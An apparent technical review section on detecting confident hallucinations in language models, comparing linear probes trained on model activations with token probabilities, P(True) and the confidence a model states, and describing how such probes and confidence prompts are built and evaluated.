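# Detecting confident hallucinations: probes on a model's activations compared with its stated confidence

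## Confident hallucinations and the two signals compared

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It usually answers a factual question fluently, whether or not its training supplied the fact. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. One way to detect hallucinations is to ask the model to state its confidence. Another is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while answering.

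A confident hallucination is a committed answer that the model gave with high confidence and that someone has checked and found false. For example, a user asks for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century chemist. The model answers 1847 and, when the user asks how sure it is, says 95%, but the parish register lists 1852. If the model had said "Perhaps around 1850, but I am not certain", that would have been a hedged answer, which offers a claim and marks it as uncertain. "I don't know" would have been an abstention.

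Studies define "high" confidence differently. A study could set the threshold at a stated confidence of 90%. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, samples eight further answers to the same question and counts the original as confident only if all eight agree with it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, compute certainty scores from the model's outputs and set the threshold where it best separates hallucinations from correct answers. The chemist's birth year could count as a confident answer under only some of these definitions.

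Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. None of the answers was hedged, but they contradict each other, so anyone who repeated the question would have noticed. Wang found many errors without such contradictions. On questions about company filings, 19% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were wrong and unanimous across all eight resamples. A reader who discounts hedged answers would miss these errors, and so would an automatic filter that sends low-probability answers to a reviewer.

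Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that found 31 distinct frameworks for it. They use the broadest definition, which counts any error as a hallucination. Detection scores from different papers may therefore cover quite different mistakes.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident guessing to the way developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model fits the statistics of a large body of text. If a birthday appears only once in that text, the model has no pattern from which to infer it. Under their idealised assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for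 a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score.

If a wrong answer instead deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *t*; a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of three points. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, under equivalent rules stated in the prompt. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below the zero they would have received by never answering.

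Human taste probably has the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models, which score answers during later training, inherit this preference.

Models also make some confident errors even when they know the answer. Simhi and colleagues kept only questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The model then answered some of them incorrectly, and its certainty was above the cut-off for between 10% and 40% of those hallucinations.

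### Two meanings of "grounded"

"Grounded" can mean supported by a document the model received, or supported by reliable facts about the world. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out that research on summarisation generally uses the document sense, so a summary that adds a detail missing from the article counts as a hallucination even if the detail is true. They test claims against facts about the world, without a document.

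An answer can be true but unsupported by the source, or supported but false. Suppose the model is given a biography of the chemist that omits the birth year, and it correctly answers 1852. The document doesn't support that answer, and if the model was guessing, it was right by luck. Lucky guesses are rare for birthdays, where only one date in 365 is right, and common for yes-or-no questions. A grader who checks only whether answers are true will mark a lucky guess the same as a well-supported answer.

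If the model is given a biography that misprints the year as 1847, the answer "1847" is grounded in the document but false. A model can therefore produce a confident hallucination while reporting its source faithfully. This also happens without a document, because models reproduce errors from their training text. A detector that works perfectly for one sense of "grounded" (faithful to the source or true of the world) may fail for the other, and the labels on its training examples determine which sense it learns.

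### What a probe reads

A model processes text as tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, can reach a model as D/EEP/SEE/K, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in the name.

For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, known as the residual stream. The vector passes through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer uses the current vectors for that token and earlier ones to compute an update, which it adds to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell used two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at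 each layer. A twenty-token answer from such a model produces 640 vectors that the user doesn't see.

A linear probe takes one such vector, or an average of several, and turns it into a score:

$$m = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here *h* is the vector, *w* holds one weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, researchers collect many answers, label each as true or false, and adjust *w* and *b* until *m* tends to be high for the true ones and low for the false ones. Training the probe does not change the language model. Wang's probe averages the vectors over all the tokens of an answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Running a trained probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

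A probe learns to predict whatever its labels describe. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports two sets of probes on the same kind of activations, one trained to predict whether the answer was correct and the other to predict the confidence that the model would state. Only the first kind could detect confident hallucinations, because the second would at best reproduce the stated confidence, which the user can already get by asking the model.

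### Three measurements called confidence

The literature uses "confidence" for at least three measurements, and they can disagree about the same answer.

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is the confidence a model's output expresses, in words or as a number. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, obtains it with a second prompt that requests a confidence rating from 0 to 1 for the proposed answer. The detector's risk score is one minus that rating. The choice of how to ask for confidence matters.

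Output-level confidence is a score researchers compute from a model's outputs without asking the model how certain it is. The version that takes the least compute uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which depend on wording as well as truth. Azaria and Mitchell found that a model gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than a longer, true sentence about water being essential. Another version, self-consistency, is the share of repeated answers that agree with the original. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty over the meanings of repeated answers, so two phrasings of one idea do not count as a disagreement.

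P(True) falls between activation probes and stated confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability the model assigns to "True". Like stated confidence, this method asks the model about its answer, but it takes the score from the output probabilities rather than from a number the model writes.

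For the chemist, a model could state 95% confidence while giving the token sequence "1847" a probability of 0.4, repeating that year in three of eight further answers, and assigning "True" a probability of 0.55. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kumaran had models answer and report their confidence, then later decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities, after calibration, tracked correctness.

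Claims that a probe "beats confidence" do not always refer to the confidence a model states. Orgad and colleagues report a clear win for probes, but their main comparison is with token probabilities and P(True). Wang compares probes with the same two signals and uses self-consistency to decide which answers count as confident. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the opposite result, with output confidence beating the probe in six of the seven models larger than 410 million parameters, but it also measured confidence by token probability. None of these comparisons shows whether a probe improves on the confidence a model states, such as 95%.

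### Ranking and calibration

Two properties make a confidence signal useful. The first is the ability to rank false answers as more suspect than true ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

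The second is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Similarly, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence.

Take three birth years, of which the model gets one right, and two possible sets of stated confidence:

| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
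|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist | yes | 99% | 33% |
| Second scientist | no | 96% | 33% |
| Third scientist | no | 95% | 33% |

Signal A puts the true answer above both false ones. There are two pairs of one true and one false answer, it orders both correctly, and its AUROC is 1. Yet its average confidence is about 97% and only a third of the answers are right, so its calibration is dreadful. Signal B matches the accuracy almost exactly and cannot tell the answers apart, which leaves it with an AUROC of 0.5. (Three answers are far too few to measure either property in practice.)

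AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. Shrinking Signal A's numbers to 60%, 25% and 15% would greatly improve its calibration but leave its AUROC at 1. Such corrections can be simple. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly miscalibrated after training on human feedback, and that a single adjustment to how sharply the models spread their probabilities largely fixed this. So even strong evidence that models are overconfident does not show that their stated confidence is useless for finding errors. A model whose stated confidence is 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong is overconfident, but anyone who knows to put a threshold between those two values can use its stated confidence to detect its mistakes.

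### Where the question comes from

The early studies of both signals used models that are now long out of date. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that P(True) could separate correct from incorrect answers on trivia, arithmetic and code. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and sat close to 50% for typical answers. They also tried to have models predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer, either by stating a percentage or through an extra output attached to the network. Early experiments with stated percentages brought no major gains, and they continued with the extra output. A year later Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network as a classifier on the activations that 6,084 true and false sentences produced, always testing it on a topic absent from its training. Half the sentences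 were true, and the classifier averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on another. Prompting the first model to judge the sentences, with a few examples, was barely better than chance. A hallucination detector has to judge sentences the model wrote itself, and on 245 of these the classifier reached only 56% to 64% accuracy before they adjusted its threshold. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later applied the same classifier to altered versions of true and false statements, and concluded that such representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

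### The question

Does a probe separate a model's false confident answers from its true ones better than the model's stated confidence does?

The restriction to confident answers excludes errors in answers the model already hedged on. If the model had hedged about the chemist, the user would already have had a warning, and a probe that flagged the same answer would have added little. Probes are compared with stated confidence because they require more work. Asking a model how sure it is takes one more sentence, while a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, so it is worth using only if it finds errors that asking would miss.

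## Building a probe for grounded and ungrounded claims

Fitting a probe is ordinary statistics. It is harder to decide what the labels should record and which of the many activation vectors to use as the probe's input.

### From answers to scores

For short factual answers, the procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Have the model answer a large set of questions with known answers. Orgad and colleagues let it write freely, taking the most probable token at each step, and drop any abstentions.
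2. Label each answer. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, show GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it returns "true" or "false".
3. Record the activations, either while the model writes or afterwards by teacher forcing, which means feeding the finished text back through the model. Both routes give the same vectors, because a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token.
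4. Choose a token and a layer to read.
5. If the probe is to use several tokens, pool their vectors into one, for instance by averaging them.
6. Standardise the vectors. From each number, subtract its mean over the training answers and divide by its standard deviation, so that no number dominates merely because its range is large.
7. Fit the probe's weights.
8. Score answers that played no part in the earlier steps, and compute the AUROC.

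The last step requires splitting the data at the start. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) uses 70% of its examples for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings such as the layer) and 20% for the final test. If researchers choose the layer by its score on the test answers, they inflate the probe's score. Bhatnagar and colleagues report each method in their main comparison at its best-performing layer, which treats the methods alike but may overstate how well any of them would do on new questions.

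### Fitting the weights

The probe's score has the same logistic form as before, now written *p* for the probability that the answer is true:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Logistic regression chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The first part is the log loss. If the probe gives a true answer *p* = 0.9, that answer contributes 0.11 to the sum. A false answer with the same score contributes 2.30.

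The second part is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which matters because probes often have more weights than training examples. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, trained a probe on 3,374 claims for Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors each hold 4,096 numbers. A linear probe of that size can almost always split its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect training score is no evidence that it has found a real pattern. The penalty discourages the probe from relying on accidental patterns, and researchers can choose its strength, λ, using the validation answers. Han and colleagues penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, which sets many weights to exactly zero. CH-Wang and colleagues use no penalty, but stop training once the validation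 score has not improved for ten passes through the data.

A simpler method needs no optimisation at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

They first centre the data, so the formula needs no constant *b*. Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. True statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), but some unrelated property, such as wording, adds a random amount *f* to both numbers. A true statement now lies at (1 + *f*, *f*) and a false one at (−1 + *f*, *f*). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth alone moves the activations. A probe that uses it reads only the first number,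 so it misjudges a true statement whenever *f* is below −1. Logistic regression instead finds a direction near (1, −1), because the first number minus the second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, whatever *f* is.

Marks and Tegmark correct for this interference by multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together within each class:

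$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$$

In the example, the correction turns (2, 0) into roughly (1, −1). They apply it only when the test data resemble the training data, because the interference may differ in other data.

Difference-of-means probes classified new kinds of statement about as accurately as logistic regression on the two larger models tested, and less accurately on the smallest. Their main advantage was in changing how a model treats a statement. Shifting the activations of false statements along the difference-of-means direction, to make the 13-billion-parameter model treat them as true, achieved up to 85% of the full effect, compared with at most 33% for the logistic regression direction. This is useful for studying how a model represents truth, but a hallucination detector only has to sort answers, so accuracy matters more and either method is a reasonable choice.

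### Why the probe is usually linear

A larger classifier, such as a small neural network, can learn patterns that no weighted sum captures, but it can also more easily fit chance patterns in a small training set. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest gap, were the most accurate, and a multilayer neural network was weaker. Han and colleagues found that boosted decision trees did marginally better than logistic regression, with the best validation AUROCs of both between 0.79 and 0.80. A support vector machine doesn't produce probabilities, so *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fits a logistic curve to its scores.

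Bhatnagar and colleagues instead used nonlinear detectors with 3 to 37 million parameters, and they had about 31,000 labelled answers per model from one trivia dataset alone. A small transformer did best, beating a simpler network by 0.8 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. They compared these detectors only with one another, so it is unclear how close a linear probe would have come.

A linear probe's success is also easier to interpret. It can succeed only if the activations already separate true answers from false ones along a single direction. A large classifier might compute the distinction from other information in the activations, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model itself computed. For someone who only wants to catch errors, the stronger reasons to start with a linear probe are that it needs fewer labels and is easier to check.

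### Four targets with similar names

Papers describe probes for "hallucination", "truthfulness" and "factuality" as though these were one target. Their labels record at least four different things. For the misprinted biography of the chemist, from which the model answers "1847", the labels would be:

| Target | What the label records | Label in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Support in a supplied text | Does the document back the claim? | supported |
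| Truth of a written statement | Is the sentence true, whoever wrote it? | false |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | Did this model answer this question correctly? | wrong |
| Familiarity with an entity | Can this model recall facts about the chemist? | probably unfamiliar |

CH-Wang and colleagues built probes to detect when a model's response isn't supported by the text it was given. Annotators marked the unsupported passages in Llama-2-13B's news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. The best probes identified responses containing such passages with F1 scores of 0.75 for summaries, 0.94 for dialogue replies and 0.90 for restaurant descriptions. (F1 combines the share of unsupported responses that are flagged with the share of flagged responses that are in fact unsupported.) A separate expert scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 on the same task. The expert's lower scores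 partly reflect differences of judgement, because the reference labels came from a vote among three annotators who agreed only moderately.

Marks and Tegmark study the truth of written statements that the model reads but doesn't write, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They explicitly exclude question answering and cases where a user asks for a wrong answer and the model gives one. They also separate truth from plausibility. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", a model tends to give the false version a higher probability than the true one. A probe they trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of such sentences, so their truth probes must rely on something besides plausibility.

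Some researchers, including Orgad and colleagues and Bhatnagar and colleagues, label whether a model's own answers are correct. Each label applies only to that model's answer, since another model may get the same question right. This target is the closest to a confident hallucination, but a probe for it may still miss some. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their detector to catch errors from missing knowledge, but not errors that a model learned from incorrect training data or made through faulty reasoning. This expectation comes from their interpretation of how the method works, not from a measurement. If it is right, the detector is most likely to miss errors that the model has learned as facts.

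In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied whether models recognize the entities they are asked about. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They used a sparse autoencoder rather than a probe. This is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they took the share of unknown entities that activated it and subtracted the share of known ones. The best direction worked for all four kinds of entity, and "Michael Joordan" activated it as an unknown entity would.

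They also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each entity. It leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, although its activations distinguished them from known ones. Its stated confidence was therefore poorly calibrated, but it may still have been generally higher for known entities than for unknown ones.

Familiarity differs from correctness because a model can know a great deal about a person and still get one date wrong. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for directions that predict wrong answers, and the best one in a two-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.73. In the chemist's case, a familiarity signal would probably be the same whether the document gave 1847 or 1852, and a perfect probe for document support would mark the false answer as supported. The kind of training example also matters, even when the probe's target stays the same. On restaurant descriptions,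 CH-Wang and colleagues' F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when they trained on errors they had constructed instead of the model's own.

### Where to read the activations

Some probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. This allows a system to send a risky question to a stronger model without waiting for a bad answer. However, these activations are the same whatever the model goes on to write, so if it answers 1847 on one attempt and 1852 on the next, the probe gives both answers the same score. The probe can estimate whether the model tends to get this question right, but not whether a particular answer is right.

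Bhatnagar and colleagues trained detectors with and without the answer's tokens on twelve combinations of model and dataset. Including the answer improved detection in all twelve. AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 2 on another question set. On multiple-choice questions that required several steps of reasoning, the score climbed steadily as the detector received more of the answer.

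Orgad and colleagues look for the exact answer tokens, the ones whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". In practice another prompted model locates them. The signal was strong immediately after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and partly recovered towards the end. The AUROCs below are for two models of seven and eight billion parameters:

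| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token written | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token score in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The bottom row is an output-level score, computed from the model's raw scores for the tokens it wrote. It outperforms the probe at the last token in two of the four columns, but the probe at the exact answer outperforms it in all four. The choice of token can therefore determine which method performs better. That choice also affects the output-level score, which reached only 0.63 for Mistral on trivia when Orgad and colleagues took the minimum over the whole response. A comparison would unfairly favour the probe if it used the exact answer tokens for the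 probe and the full response for the competing method.

Wang averages over the whole answer, which avoids having to locate the tokens that state the fact but dilutes their contribution. If two tokens of a forty-token answer hold the chemist's birth year, they make up 5% of the average. When Bhatnagar and colleagues had to compress a sequence into one vector, using the last token beat both averaging and taking the maximum, by 1.1 to 2.3 points of AUROC.

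Probes tend to work better on late tokens because a transformer carries information only forwards. Han and colleagues probed single claims and obtained an AUROC of 0.80 at the last token, 0.77 at the one before it and 0.55 at the first, where the model had not yet processed the claim. Marks and Tegmark used activations from the punctuation mark at the end of each sentence. Activations at the final word sometimes clustered by that word, so that sentences ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

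The best layer to probe is usually after the early layers but before the last. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that probe performance peaked around layer 20 of 28 in one model and layer 14 of 32 in another. They suggest that the final layers discard information about confidence that the model doesn't need to choose the next token. The choice of layer may not be critical, since CH-Wang and colleagues reached 95% of their best score as early as layer 4.

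### A probe for every token

One score per answer is enough when the answer is a birth year. But a long reply about the chemist's life may give correct dates and invented publications, and a reader needs to know which claims are invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores each token as the model writes it.

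They prompted models for detailed answers on topics such as science, biography and law. A stronger model with web search then marked the entities in each answer, such as names, dates and citations, and labelled each marked span *s* as supported (0) or hallucinated (1). The probe reads a layer 95% of the way through the model and uses the same logistic formula to give each token *i* a probability *pᵢ* of belonging to a hallucinated entity, so a high value here indicates a likely hallucination. An entity's score is the highest *pᵢ* among its tokens.

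Training such a probe on every token separately causes a problem. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the whole span carries the label 1, although "born" and "in" are harmless. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} a_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is the log loss for one example. The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the marked spans. The weight *a* is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 elsewhere, because there is far more ordinary text than entity text.

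Suppose the probe scores "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token loss is about 6.3, nearly all of it from the three low scores. The span loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to flag the span. For a supported entity, a single high score produces a large span loss, so every token has to score low to keep the loss small. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss gives the probe many examples to learn from early on, and the span loss later lets it concentrate on the tokens where the error occurs.

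A second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights inserted into the layers below the probe. Training then adjusts the activations as well as the probe.

Obeso and colleagues compared both versions with three output-level scores. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability. Entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible tokens. For semantic entropy, they cut the text just before an entity and compared the meanings of ten sampled continuations. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

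| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Training included no medical or mathematical questions, so the results on them are encouraging. The linear probe led less consistently on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where entropy beat it on trivia (0.94 to 0.92) and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics. The trivia scores are also inflated for every method, because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

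In an appendix, Obeso and colleagues also showed the model a sentence from its own reply and asked whether it contained a hallucination, "Yes" or "No". They used only sentences whose entities were all supported or all hallucinated, so that each sentence had a clear label. This self-evaluation reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one, and fine-tuning the models for the task added little. The test is closer to P(True) than to a stated percentage, and it covers all the sentences instead of only those the model was sure of. Still, the results suggest that asking the model works reasonably well for short answers and poorly for details in long ones.

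The adapters also change what the model writes. With the default settings, a judge model preferred the adapted Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 34% of comparisons, and the adapted model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Obeso and colleagues largely fixed this by penalising differences between the adapted and original models' token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, the adapted model won 53% of comparisons and the probe's AUROC on long answers stayed at 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe. In some examples with a weaker penalty, the adapted model was more cautious than the original, adding after a wrong answer that it could not confirm it. Because the adapters may alter stated confidence, a comparison with a LoRA probe should use the original model's stated confidence.

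A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many errors. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of supported entities, the best probes caught about 70% of hallucinated ones in long answers. In a text with 800 supported entities and 200 hallucinated ones, a probe with these rates would catch about 140 of the hallucinated entities, miss about 60, and falsely flag 80 supported ones.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replacing the answer with an abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but the share it attempted fell from 76% to 19%. Per thousand questions, wrong answers fell from about 550 to 95 and right answers from about 210 to 95. They acknowledge that losing around half of the correct answers would be too much for most uses.

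The focus on entities is another limitation, because a sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty and be false only in what it says about them. The annotation sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method isn't designed for them.

### A probe for whole claims

Han and colleagues score claims instead of entities, which suits errors about how real entities are related. After the model writes a long answer, GPT-4o-mini splits it into short claims that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names. The researchers feed each claim back through a language model by teacher forcing, take the activations at the claim's last token and apply a linear probe or boosted trees. In their example, a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin falsely claims that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the probe gives that claim a 48% probability of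 being true.

The model reads each claim as a separate sentence, without the original question, so this is a probe for the truth of written statements. One practical benefit is that the model reading the claim doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. However, the method can't start until there is text to split into claims, depends on how well the second model splits it, and treats each claim as independent of the others.

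Han and colleagues trained their probes on claims about varied topics and tested them on biographies. AUROC rose with model size, from 0.73 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. These figures are lower than those of Obeso and colleagues, but the two studies used different units, labels and test sets, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. Han and colleagues also describe their probes as well calibrated. Their evidence is that accuracy rises as they discard the claims with the lowest scores, which shows that the probes rank claims well but not that they are calibrated.

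The probes outperformed semantic entropy and P(True), and roughly matched the best methods based on repeated answers while using up to a hundredth of the computation. One of those methods combined self-consistency with the model's stated confidence in each claim. The main comparison includes results only for the combination, so it doesn't show how well stated confidence would have done alone.

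## Eliciting the model's stated confidence

Stated confidence is text that the model generates when asked how confident it is. The score therefore depends on the timing and wording of the question, the scale, and how a program parses the reply. A careless prompt can make a probe look better than it is by making the stated confidence it is compared with less accurate.

### Five ways to ask

For the chemist's birth year, the main formats might look like this:

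| Format | Sample prompt | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "Give the chemist's birth year, then a whole number from 0 to 100 for your confidence in it." | The request may change the answer |
| Number afterwards | "You answered 1847. From 0 to 100, how likely is that to be correct?" | Models favour their own answers |
| Number beforehand | "Don't answer yet. From 0 to 100, how likely are you to get this question right?" | The score can't tell one answer from another |
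| Graded words | "You answered 1847. Is that almost certainly right, probably right, doubtful or probably wrong?" | The words have no fixed numerical value |
| Hedges scored by a judge | To a second model: "From 0 to 10, how certain does this answer sound? Ignore whether it is true." | Short answers rarely contain hedges |

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used the first format, asking five open models for a best guess and the probability that it was right. This takes only one query, but the model generates its answer from a prompt that already mentions confidence, so anyone comparing this probability with a probe should take the activations from the same reply.

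Asking for the model's confidence in a separate query after it has answered leaves the answer unchanged, so researchers can try many prompts on the same set of answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this format to compare prompts that present an answer as the model's own with prompts that attribute the same answer to the user. Models state more confidence when the answer is presented as their own.

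Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers they hadn't written. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence in a correct reference answer was on average only 0.056 higher than in another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer received less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers. When a model had answered wrongly, it was slightly more confident in its own answer than in another model's wrong answer, although the prompt didn't include the source of either.

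If the model is asked for its confidence before it answers, it gives the same score whether it then answers 1847 or 1852. A probe that reads the end of the question has the same limit.

Graded words such as "probably" avoid false precision, but someone has to decide what probability each one represents. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists a probability range beside each of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Without such ranges, researchers can still rank answers by the order of the words.

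Scoring hedges in free text needs no extra question to the model, and it suits long answers better than short ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used GPT-4o-mini to look for words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in a set of trivia answers, most of them a few tokens long, and found none, so a judge could not have ranked the answers by their hedging. Because hedged answers don't count as confident hallucinations, scoring hedges is more useful for removing them from a test set than for finding errors among the answers that remain.

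### Bunched scores and unreadable replies

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six large models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

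Even so, these scores ranked answers fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88 across all confidence levels. About a fifth of the answers to which Gemini gave exactly 100 were wrong. Stated confidence can't separate these from the correct ones because they all have the same score, so its AUROC within this group is 0.5.

The scale on which a model rates its confidence makes some difference to how useful the rating is. Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after allowing for task difficulty, with 1 as the ideal. All seven models in this part of the study scored higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Unusual ranges made the ratings worse: when the prompt set the range at 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top, and when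 it set the range at 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside it.

Another remedy is to average the percentages the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* records the probability that the model gives to every percentage from 0 to 100. Suppose that for one answer the model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "80" a probability of 0.1, and for another answer it gives them 0.7 and 0.3. It would most likely write 95 both times, but the averages are 93.5 and 90.5, which breaks the tie. This method needs access to output probabilities, and the average is not strictly the confidence the model stated.

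Some replies contain no usable number. In Kim and Kang's tests, the worst combination of model and dataset yielded a readable answer and score for only 90% of questions, because long answers often reached the length limit before the model had written its probability. Dropping those replies disproportionately removes long answers, which may not be typical. If one signal is missing for an answer, the comparison should leave that answer out for both signals or give the missing score a value fixed in advance.

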